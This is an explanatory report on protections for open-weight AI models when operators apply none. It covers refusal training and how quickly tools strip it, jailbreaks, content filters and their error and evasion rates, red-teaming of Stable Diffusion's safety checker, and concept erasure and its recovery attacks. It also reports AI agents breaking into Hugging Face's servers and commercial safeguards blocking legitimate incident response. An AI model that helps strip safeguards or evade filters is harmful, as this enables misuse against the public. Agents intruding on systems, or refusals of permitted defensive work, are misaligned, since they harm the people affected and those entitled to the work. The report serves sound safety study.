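# Protections against misuse of open-weight AI models when the operator applies none

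## Open-weight models and operators who leave safety out

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, are "freely available for download and adaptation", in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on release policy. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are open-weight, while Claude and ChatGPT are not. Developers usually train some resistance to misuse into the models they publish, and sometimes supply separate safeguards, but whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to keep any of these protections. If the operator keeps none, the remaining protections come from what the model never learned, the decision to publish it, the websites that distribute copies, the law, and the obstacles to turning a harmful output into a harmful act.

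### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A large model has billions of them. A language model converts text into numbers, combines these with its weights through a long series of calculations, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It selects one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most image generators use their weights to turn random noise into a picture, step by step.

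The operator of an open-weight model is whoever runs it, on their own hardware or a rented machine, for themselves or for others. To run the model, they must load its weights into a separate program, which determines what happens to a request before it reaches the model and to the output afterwards. The operator chooses this program, and if it has no checks, requests and outputs go unchecked.

Operators can also change the model. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Companies use it to fit a general model to their own documents and tasks. Another way is to add an adapter, a small file of weights that changes what the model produces without altering the original file. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). People share adapters online much as they share models, including adapters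 for making sexual deepfakes of real people.

Developers use refusal training to teach a model to decline harmful requests. This training changes how the model responds to a subject but leaves in place most of what it learned about that subject. A model that declines to discuss a poison still contains whatever it learned about poisons in training, so an operator who removes the refusals does not have to supply the information.

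### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

On a closed service, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore screen each request, ban an account, fix a weakness for all customers at once, or withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

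Safeguards on closed models also fail. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's refusals across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, 2026). But xAI and Google can patch the models their customers use.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or cut off the use of copies that people have already downloaded. A model can run on a private computer without an internet connection, so the developer sees no requests and has no account to ban. Taking down the download page slows further spread but does not remove existing copies. The operator can also modify the weights and share the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the developer's loss of control over released weights as permanent in *How Far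 Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

Many open-weight models are also available as hosted services. Z.ai, for example, runs its model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and can filter requests there as a closed developer would, but the downloaded model does not include those filters.

### Three kinds of operator

Some operators leave out safeguards through neglect. A small company building a customer chatbot, or a hobbyist with a gaming computer, may load the weights, see that the model works and add nothing else. They don't object to safeguards and would probably keep one that was on by default.

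Others reject safeguards on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the author of a popular tool for removing refusals, told the US broadcaster NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He compares AI models to search engines and argues that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, this would lock in their power. His interview appears in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026). People without such political views may want unrestricted models for practical reasons. Security researchers need answers to the kinds of questions that models are trained to refuse, and a police force might use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack.

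Privacy gives operators who intend harm another reason to prefer open models. In his 2025 conference talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online. The foundation has observed that offenders favour open models for generating such images because the models run offline on the offender's own device, where there is little opportunity for moderation. Evidence on other crimes is thinner. NPR's examples include a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended Weidmann's tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Nobody knows how many such operators there are, because local use leaves the developer with no record.

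Someone who removes a model's safeguards on principle and uploads the result makes the unprotected model available to every later user, including people with no technical skill and people with bad intentions.

### Where protections sit

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* divides protections into model-based, scaffolding-based and procedural ones. Model-based protections are part of the weights, scaffolding consists of external tools released with the model, and procedural measures include audits, staged release and the choice not to publish. A slightly different distinction matters when the operator applies no safeguards: whether a protection is in the weights, in software beside the model, or somewhere the operator has no control over.

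Every copy of a model includes the protections built into its weights. The usual example is refusal training, but developers can also remove knowledge after training or keep dangerous material out of the training data. An operator must tamper with the model to remove these protections, and the effort required varies widely. AISI reports that an operator can undo current protective fine-tuning in minutes with a few dozen training examples, while models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning more than ten times better than models with defences added later.

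Content filters are classifiers, separate from the model, that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. An operator can leave them out. AISI still considers them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made parts for developers who build products on an open model.

The operator does not control the developer's decision to release the model, the rules of model repositories and hosting companies, the law, or later barriers such as a software patch that closes a security hole before an attacker uses it. None of these protections depends on how the operator has set up the model, although several need other people to cooperate.

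| Location of the protection | Operator who neglects safeguards | Operator who rejects them on principle | Operator who intends harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Works by default, if the developer built it in | Works until this operator removes it or finds an altered copy | Works only while removal costs too much time, money or skill |
| In software beside the model | Works if it comes switched on | No effect | No effect |
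| Outside the operator's reach | Works; clear rules and safe defaults at a host may be enough | Can limit access; legal duties may change the conduct of those who operate openly | Can deny the model or block the final act; law deters mainly those who fear detection |

### How often people remove refusals

Removing refusals used to require specialist knowledge. In May 2026 the Financial Times used Weidmann's tool to remove refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a lethal toxin that the original had declined. In tests that the newspaper ran with Alice, an AI security company, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded space, produced code for stealing credit card information and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Google called the removal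 of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models". The Financial Times article, syndicated in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, shows that the altered models comply, but gives little information about whether their answers were accurate or would have helped an attacker.

Weidmann told the newspaper that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models since he released it in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own claims, and downloads overstate the number of users because one person or automated system can fetch the same file many times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

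Counts from Hugging Face, the largest repository of open models, show the same trend. In May 2026, NPR found over 6,000 models there under the name of the most popular removal method, compared with about 600 in 2024. CBS News counted more than 8,000 under the same term in the autumn. Casper counted about 7,000 in November 2025, but he also searched for a second, broader term, so his number is not directly comparable. All of these counts are of listings, and a single altered model is often listed in several sizes and file formats. However, a roughly tenfold rise in under two years is too large for duplicates alone to explain.

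Some models have few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found that it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received (dual-use tasks have both legitimate and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on it. These findings come from The Next Web, which took them from the news site TechCrunch and does not give the number of tasks or make clear whether GLM-5.2 ran on Z.ai's own service. AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and that the DeepSeek model's occasional refusals took little effort to get past. GLM-5.2's weights would therefore provide very little protection in these two fields if an operator used the model unchanged and added no safeguards.

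### How far open models trail closed ones

Removing refusals makes a model compliant without making it more capable. How much harm an altered model could enable therefore depends on how capable open models are, which is usually measured by the gap between them and the best closed models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the most capable closed models by an average of four months since January. It based this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability, where the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at around three months.

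AISI's figure of four to seven months, from July 2026, covers cyber capability only. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. AISI also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack unaided. On one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and the simulated networks have no active defenders. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but judged its overall capability to be on par with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

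It is less certain whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, which would mean the gap had narrowed markedly. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of delaying open releases, notes that the earlier range rests on internal evaluations with no public breakdown by model. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though poor performance by the companies hosting the open models may have inflated the private figure.

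All these estimates put the delay at months, and for some tasks the open models are far cheaper. A full cyber-range run cost AISI roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well on the ranges. The open-model estimates use the developers' advertised rates, but AISI ran the models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. The largest open models are too big for an ordinary home computer, so operators without a rented machine or expensive hardware have to use smaller ones. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that these smaller models trail the frontier by a year or less.

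### What openness gives in return

The freedom that lets an operator discard safeguards also has legitimate uses. AISI lists private hosting without sending data back to the provider, adaptation to specific tasks, and a stable base that no company can alter or retire. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Anthropic did not sign, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

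An attack on Hugging Face in the same month illustrated the companies' argument. OpenAI agents had broken into its servers, and its staff wanted to use AI to analyse the intruders' actions, which numbered more than 17,000 according to SC Media. They first tried leading models behind commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept the attack data and the credentials it referred to in-house. According to Hugging Face, the AI-assisted analysis took hours, while such work would usually take days.

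How much of that speed came from GLM-5.2 is unknown; *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that measuring this would require matched trials of incident response. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI doubts that such cases add up to a general advantage for defenders, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The episode still complicates the search for protections that no operator can remove. If GLM-5.2 had been trained to refuse to handle malicious code, and no one could remove that training, Hugging Face's investigators would have faced the same refusals on their own machines as on the commercial services.

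## Content filters that run beside the model

Content filters are the easiest protection for an operator to leave out, because a model runs just as well without them. Many are available. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared their own text filter with 34 others that anyone can download.

### How a filter decides what to block

A program that filters both requests and answers works in five steps:

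1. The user sends a request to the operator's program.
2. An input classifier reads the request and gives it a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the program blocks the request. Otherwise the request goes to the model.
4. The model writes an answer.
5. An output classifier scores the answer in the same way, and the program shows it to the user or withholds it.

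An operator can also run only one of the two classifiers. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's documentation for its current filter, an input classifier stops a harmful request before the model processes it, while an output classifier lets the model respond and blocks the response only if it is harmful. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering requests prevented more violations than filtering answers but also led to more refusals overall.

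Most recent text filters are themselves language models, fine-tuned to write "safe" or "unsafe" instead of a reply. A filter's score is the probability it gives to "unsafe". Oblakov and colleagues' filter picks whichever verdict is more probable, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. One version of the filter in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses a more elaborate rule, flagging an answer if the score reaches 0.91 at any point in the text or 0.86 at three points in a row.

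Many filters can check an answer only once it is complete. If the program displays text as the model generates it, the user may read any harmful part before the filter can block it. Alibaba's Qwen team therefore made a version of its Qwen3Guard filter that scores the answer fragment by fragment.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks by mistake. Precision is the share of blocked items that really are harmful. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score, F1:

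F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

In August 2022 Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion with a filter that checked finished images. The code was public, but the developers did not document how the filter worked or what it looked for. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed both in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

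The filter relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into long lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained CLIP so that a picture and a caption describing it have similar embeddings. After Stable Diffusion produced an image, the filter computed the image's embedding x and compared it with 17 stored embeddings, each representing an unwanted concept c. The measure was cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when treated as vectors:

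cos(x, c) = (x · c) ÷ (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

The closer the value is to 1, the more closely the image matches the concept. Each concept had its own threshold, and if the image's value for any concept exceeded that concept's threshold, the program replaced the image with a black picture. The filter also held three "special care" embeddings. If an image was close to one of these, the filter lowered all 17 thresholds, which made the image more likely to be blocked.

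Rando and colleagues recovered the exact wording of 15 of the 17 concepts and found near matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts were depictions of children. The filter therefore let through violence and gore. This included violence against children, because a special care match only made the filter stricter about sexual content. The filter also placed no limits on realistic pictures of real people. It missed some sexual content too, and one reworded request produced explicit images that passed about half the time.

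The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump close to one of the stored concepts. These were spot checks, and the researchers did not estimate an overall error rate.

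Newer image filters cover more subjects. ShieldGemma 2, which Google introduced in *Safer and Multimodal*, checks for dangerous and violent content as well as sexually explicit images.

### Open filters for text

Some text filters come with a fixed list of what counts as harmful. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, defamation and false information about elections. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories for Qwen3Guard, one of which applies only to requests. According to Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2*, the text version of ShieldGemma also checks text against predefined policies, although operators can fine-tune it.

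A filter that relies on a fixed list of categories can miss harms its developers did not anticipate. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on violations of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Llama Guard 4 caught 6% of them. Its privacy category covers only sensitive information that could put someone's physical, digital or financial security at risk.

With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes a policy in ordinary language and the model reasons about whether a text violates it, so the operator can cover a new type of harm without training a new classifier. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the model to developers who lack enough examples to train their own classifier and can tolerate some delay. Several newer filters, including YuFeng-XGuard, SingGuard, Shieldstral and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), also accept the operator's own rules.

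Written policies are hard for models to apply reliably. In a test described in its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every label right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. Accuracy on any single policy must be at least that high, but the report doesn't give it. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform these models. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, ShieldGemma 2 is highly sensitive to how the user words the safety principles.

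The table compares eight filters. The F1 scores come from *TRACE* (2026), a test in English and Chinese. Its answers came from models with their refusals removed, the kind of output a filter beside an altered model would have to judge. The error rates come from Oblakov and colleagues, who used Russian requests they had assembled themselves. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Filter | Parameters | Policy | F1 on requests | F1 on answers | False positives | Harmful requests missed |
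|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Fixed | 66.5% | 62.9% | 7% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | Fixed | 60.5% | 57.9% | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | Operator's | 87.0% | 81.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Fixed | 88.4% | 83.6% | 3% | 8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | Adjustable | 88.3% | 86.1% | 3% | 10% |
| SingGuard | 2 billion | Operator's | – | – | 1% | 12% |
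| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Operator's | – | – | 4% | 13% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | Adjustable | – | – | 9% | 10% |

Filters with similar F1 scores can make opposite kinds of errors. In *TRACE*, most of ShieldGemma's errors were harmless texts it blocked, while most of Llama Guard 4's were harmful texts it let through. The best filter on requests, a version of PolyGuard, missed 10% of harmful requests and blocked 9% of harmless ones. In Meta's own test on English answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, with an F1 of 61%. In seven other languages, it caught an average of 43% of harmful answers.

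Other tests rank the filters differently. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 filters on 79,331 samples. A Qwen filter with 4 billion parameters had the highest recall, 84%, while larger filters such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed up to 75% of the unsafe content. Yet gpt-oss-safeguard did well in *TRACE*. One likely reason for the difference is that it has no default policy (*AprielGuard*, 2025), so testers have to write their own, and the results depend partly on how well they do it. The benchmark also counted profanity as unsafe, and Llama Guard 4 has no category for it.

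The definition of "harmful" can change a filter's score considerably. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Switching the largest version from loose to strict raised its F1 on one benchmark from 76.0% to 91.4% and lowered it on another from 82.8% to 68.9%. The Qwen team reports an average of 90% for requests, but that average uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. An operator cannot know in advance which mode will do better on new requests.

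Published scores probably overstate the filters' performance in another way. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), all ten filters tested were less accurate on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 from public benchmarks. The drops ranged from 6.3% to 57.2%, with the largest for Qwen3Guard, which had the highest overall accuracy. The new set is small, but filters may well have seen public test questions in training. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 21% of one public test set overlapped with their own filter's training data. Filters also do much worse when people disguise what they want. One type of attack in *TRACE* cut YuFeng-XGuard's F1 on answers from 86% to 35%.

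### Why coverage matters more than accuracy

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate blocks 95 of the harmful requests. It also blocks 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so just over half of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Benchmarks make this problem look smaller because they contain a much larger share of harmful items. The filter in the example has an F1 of 65%, but its F1 would be 97% if half of the requests were harmful. In the same example, a filter with Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 would catch 69 harmful items and block 1,089 harmless ones. Everyday requests would probably cause fewer false alarms than Meta's test, which draws its samples from the hazard categories. But an operator whose customers keep getting mistaken refusals has a good reason to switch the filter off.

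The calculation so far assumes that every request passes through the filter. With an open-weight model, this depends on who is running it. If only 40 of the 100 harmful requests reach operators who use the filter, it blocks 38 of them and 62 pass: the filter misses 2 and never checks the other 60. In general:

share of harmful requests blocked = coverage × recall = 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

Replacing the filter with a perfect one would block only 2 more. Raising coverage from 40% to 60% with the existing filter would block 19 more.

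The figure of 40% is an assumption, and the real share may be lower because people choose where to send their requests. Someone seeking help with a crime can try another service after a refusal, or download a model and run it without a filter. If this left only 10 of the 100 harmful requests with filtering operators, the filter would block 9 or 10. Most people with harmless requests have no reason to move, so the filter's mistakes would still affect them. But some people who want harmful output lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere, so they will still encounter the filter. Hosting companies can also increase the share of requests that are filtered by applying a filter for all their customers.

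### What surveys of exposed servers show

No survey has established what share of operators run a filter, but the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys have counted some of the machines on which people run models without a provider's supervision. They looked for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using language models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so they could find only copies that someone had opened to the internet.

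SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scans. The Hacker News (2026), in its coverage of the survey, put China's share at a little over 30%. Many hosts were short-lived, and 36% appeared in the scans only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of all hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software as well as write text.

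At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, used standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to drop its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this count a lower bound because the scans could detect only instructions that servers exposed. The scans would also miss operators who had changed the weights to remove refusals and so needed no special instructions.

The survey did not test whether any host ran a content filter, so its figure of 175,108 is not a count of unfiltered models. It also leaves out models on private computers, servers closed to outsiders, and programs other than Ollama. It does show that many people run models outside any provider's monitoring, and that it is often unclear who they are. Depending on the method, the researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of hosts.

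An exposed server also lets strangers use its model. SentinelLABS points out that an attacker can do this for free while the owner pays for the electricity. Attackers may be searching for these servers, which their owners may have left exposed through carelessness.

### Who a filter helps

Free filters are available, but installing one takes effort, so a careless operator will benefit only if a filter is already running. To download Llama Guard 4 from Hugging Face, a user has to log in, accept a licence and give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation. To use gpt-oss-safeguard, an operator has to write a policy first. Someone who has not thought about safety is unlikely to do either. Stable Diffusion's checker had gaps, but it came with the generator's public release, so careless operators did not have to look for it.

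A default filter also has to fit on the operator's machine. The most common models in the Ollama survey had 8 to 14 billion parameters and were usually compressed to save memory. Adding a 12-billion-parameter filter could double the memory needed. But the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only about 3 points lower than the largest on requests in *TRACE* and 2 points lower on answers. Filters need not be slow either. Oblakov and colleagues measured a typical delay of 14 milliseconds for their own small filter and 243 milliseconds for the slowest of the 15 they timed.

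If programs like Ollama ran a small content filter by default, it could screen requests from strangers who find an exposed server, since those strangers do not control the server's settings. Operators who reject safeguards or intend harm could turn the filter off.

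## Erasing concepts from image generators

Concept erasure changes the image generator itself, unlike a content filter. Before release, the developer edits the weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen subject, such as nudity, a celebrity's face or an artist's style.

Developers can also keep unwanted images out of the training data, but then they have to train the model from scratch. This took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), but several erasure methods finish within half an hour on one GPU.

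### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion and most other image generators are diffusion models. They produce a picture in five steps:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings.
2. The program fills a grid with random numbers. In Stable Diffusion this grid, called a latent, is a compressed version of the future picture.
3. The model predicts which part of the latent is noise, and the program subtracts some of that prediction.
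4. The program repeats the third step, often about 50 times, and the latent becomes a little clearer each time.
5. A decoder turns the finished latent into a full-size picture.

The prompt affects the picture through the noise predictions. At each step t, the model makes one prediction for the latent x with the prompt c, written e(x,c,t), and another with an empty prompt, written e(x,t). The difference between them is the effect of the prompt, and the program exaggerates it by a factor α:

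guided noise = e(x,t) + α[e(x,c,t) − e(x,t)]

This technique is called classifier-free guidance. Each prediction consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose one of them is 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.8 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With α = 7.5, a common setting, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.7. The program therefore moves the picture much further towards Van Gogh's style than the prompt alone would.

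### Training a model to steer away

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), reverses the direction of guidance and makes the reversal permanent. For a concept c, it trains the model to predict

predicted noise = e(x,t) − η[e(x,c,t) − e(x,t)]

where η sets the strength of the erasure. In the Van Gogh example, η = 1 gives 0.2 − (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4. The original model predicted 0.8 for this prompt, so the edited model now steers away from the concept.

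The training uses two copies of the model. A frozen copy supplies the two predictions on the right of the formula, and training adjusts the other copy's weights until its prediction for the prompt matches the formula's result. The developer needs only the name of the concept, because the model generates the training images. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 training steps.

Ordinary guidance then strengthens the effect. If the prediction for an empty prompt stays at 0.2, the guided value for "Van Gogh" becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3, compared with 4.7 before the edit.

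The result also depends on which weights the developer adjusts. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. It removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and has little effect on other artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers and also removes aspects of Van Gogh's style from images in other styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for removing nudity, because a model may produce nudity even when the prompt does not mention it.

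They claimed that erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later tests contradict this.

Researchers have since adapted ESD to newer generators that use flow matching. These models predict a direction of movement from noise to picture instead of the noise, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) applies the same negative guidance to that prediction. Most of the evidence on how well erasure works still comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022.

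### Editing the attention layers directly

ESD needs a training run. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a method that calculates the new weights directly. UCE changes two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One determines which parts of the picture a word affects, and the other determines what the word contributes there.

For each concept to erase, the developer chooses a replacement. An artist's name can produce the same output as the word "art", and "nudity" the same output as an empty prompt. The developer also lists concepts to preserve. If W_old is the original matrix, c_i an erased concept, v_i the output of its replacement and c_j a preserved concept, UCE looks for the matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

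Σ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first part penalises any remaining difference between an erased concept and its replacement, and the second penalises changes to the preserved concepts. A sum of this kind can be minimised exactly, which takes a computer less than a minute.

Erasing one concept while preserving another is harder when the two resemble each other. Suppose W were a single number, currently 1. The erased concept has the value 1 and should produce 0. A preserved concept has the value 0.5 and should still produce 0.5. The best compromise is W = 0.2. The erased concept then still produces 0.2, and the preserved concept produces only 0.1. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room to separate concepts, but that room runs out as the list of edits grows.

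Gandikota and colleagues tested concept erasure with artists' names. They measured picture quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The original model scored 14.5, and a model with 100 artists erased scored 15.1. With 500 artists erased, FID rose to 72.4, and the pictures also matched their captions far less closely.

### Erasing many concepts

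*MACE* (2024) combines training with direct calculation. It trains a separate LoRA adapter to remove each concept, then merges the adapters into the model's weights. It can erase up to 100 concepts, which can be of different types. One demonstration removed Bill Clinton's likeness and the style of the painter Brent Heighton together. The method also works on distilled models, which produce a picture in a few steps.

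MACE requires a training run for every concept. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes this as computationally intensive and notes that MACE does not work on autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. UCE can be used on any generator with suitable attention layers. Another method, EMCID, handles more than 1,000 edits at once, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

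Even a very long list of erased concepts covers only subjects that the developer can name. Many victims of sexual deepfakes are private individuals whose names the model does not associate with their faces. A developer cannot erase those faces in advance, so the relevant concept to erase is nudity.

### Damage to nearby concepts

Erasure methods differ in what, if anything, they substitute for the erased concept. According to *EMMA* (2025), ESD in effect replaces "cat" with an empty prompt, while other methods use a broader concept such as "animal". Forget-Me-Not has no replacement and instead reduces the influence of the word "cat" on the picture.

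Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that replacing every erased concept with the same generic one causes avoidable damage to the model's ability to generate unrelated subjects. Their method chooses a different replacement for each concept and preserves that ability better.

In *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues measured how much erasing one concept harms a model's ability to draw similar-looking things. They erased "gun" and checked whether the model could still draw cameras and phones. The unedited model scored 93% on cameras. The score fell to 87% after UCE, 68% after ESD and 40% after Co-Erasing, a method that uses sample pictures as well as text. Co-Erasing probably does worst because it also suppresses shapes that guns share with other objects. After they erased "tench", a freshwater fish, the score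 for goldfish fell from 98% to 76% with ESD and 60% with UCE.

Standard quality tests can miss this damage because they use everyday captions from the COCO dataset, most of which have little to do with the erased concept.

### Training against attacks

An erased model may still produce the concept in response to an unusual prompt. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarially trained erasure, which is meant to prevent this. The developer searches for inputs that still bring the concept back, changes the weights so that those inputs stop working, and repeats both steps. Receler, AdvUnlearn and STEREO are methods of this type.

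The search takes a lot of computation, and smaller searches find less of the concept, leaving more for an attacker to recover. Yin and colleagues compared searches on partly erased models, scoring how closely the recovered pictures matched the concept. A search with 100 random samples scored 26.2, one with 10 scored 25.0, and one with a single sample scored 23.8. Their own method, which uses knowledge in the text encoder to guide a single-sample search, scored 24.7, and the whole erasure takes four minutes.

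### Tests with prompts, embeddings and latents

A basic test of erasure is to prompt the model with the concept's name and count how often the concept appears in the images. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) added tests that do not rely on ordinary words. They erased ten everyday subjects, including airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Their tests used three kinds of input:

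- **Text prompts** were either ordinary requests or adversarial prompts designed to get round the erasure.
- **Learned embeddings** come from sample pictures and represent a subject without naming it. People normally use them to personalise a generator.
- **Inverted latents** are noisy starting points derived from an existing picture. Image-editing programs use them.

The table gives the percentage of generated pictures in which a detector found the erased subject. The figures for inverted latents are from tests with an empty prompt.

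| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embeddings from the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embeddings from the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latents from the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latents from the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The unedited model produced the subject for 96.1% of ordinary prompts, so all three methods greatly reduced how often ordinary prompts produced it. Receler's adversarial training also protected against adversarial prompts, but it gave only partial protection against embeddings derived from the erased model itself and almost none against inverted latents.

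Weng and colleagues consider direct access to an erased model "rarely realistic", but it is normal for open-weight models. The rows for the erased model therefore describe this case best.

An inverted latent comes from a picture that already contains the subject, and it preserves information about that picture. A high score in the latent results shows that the erased model can rebuild the subject from such a latent, which matters for image editing, but it is weaker evidence that the model could generate the subject without one.

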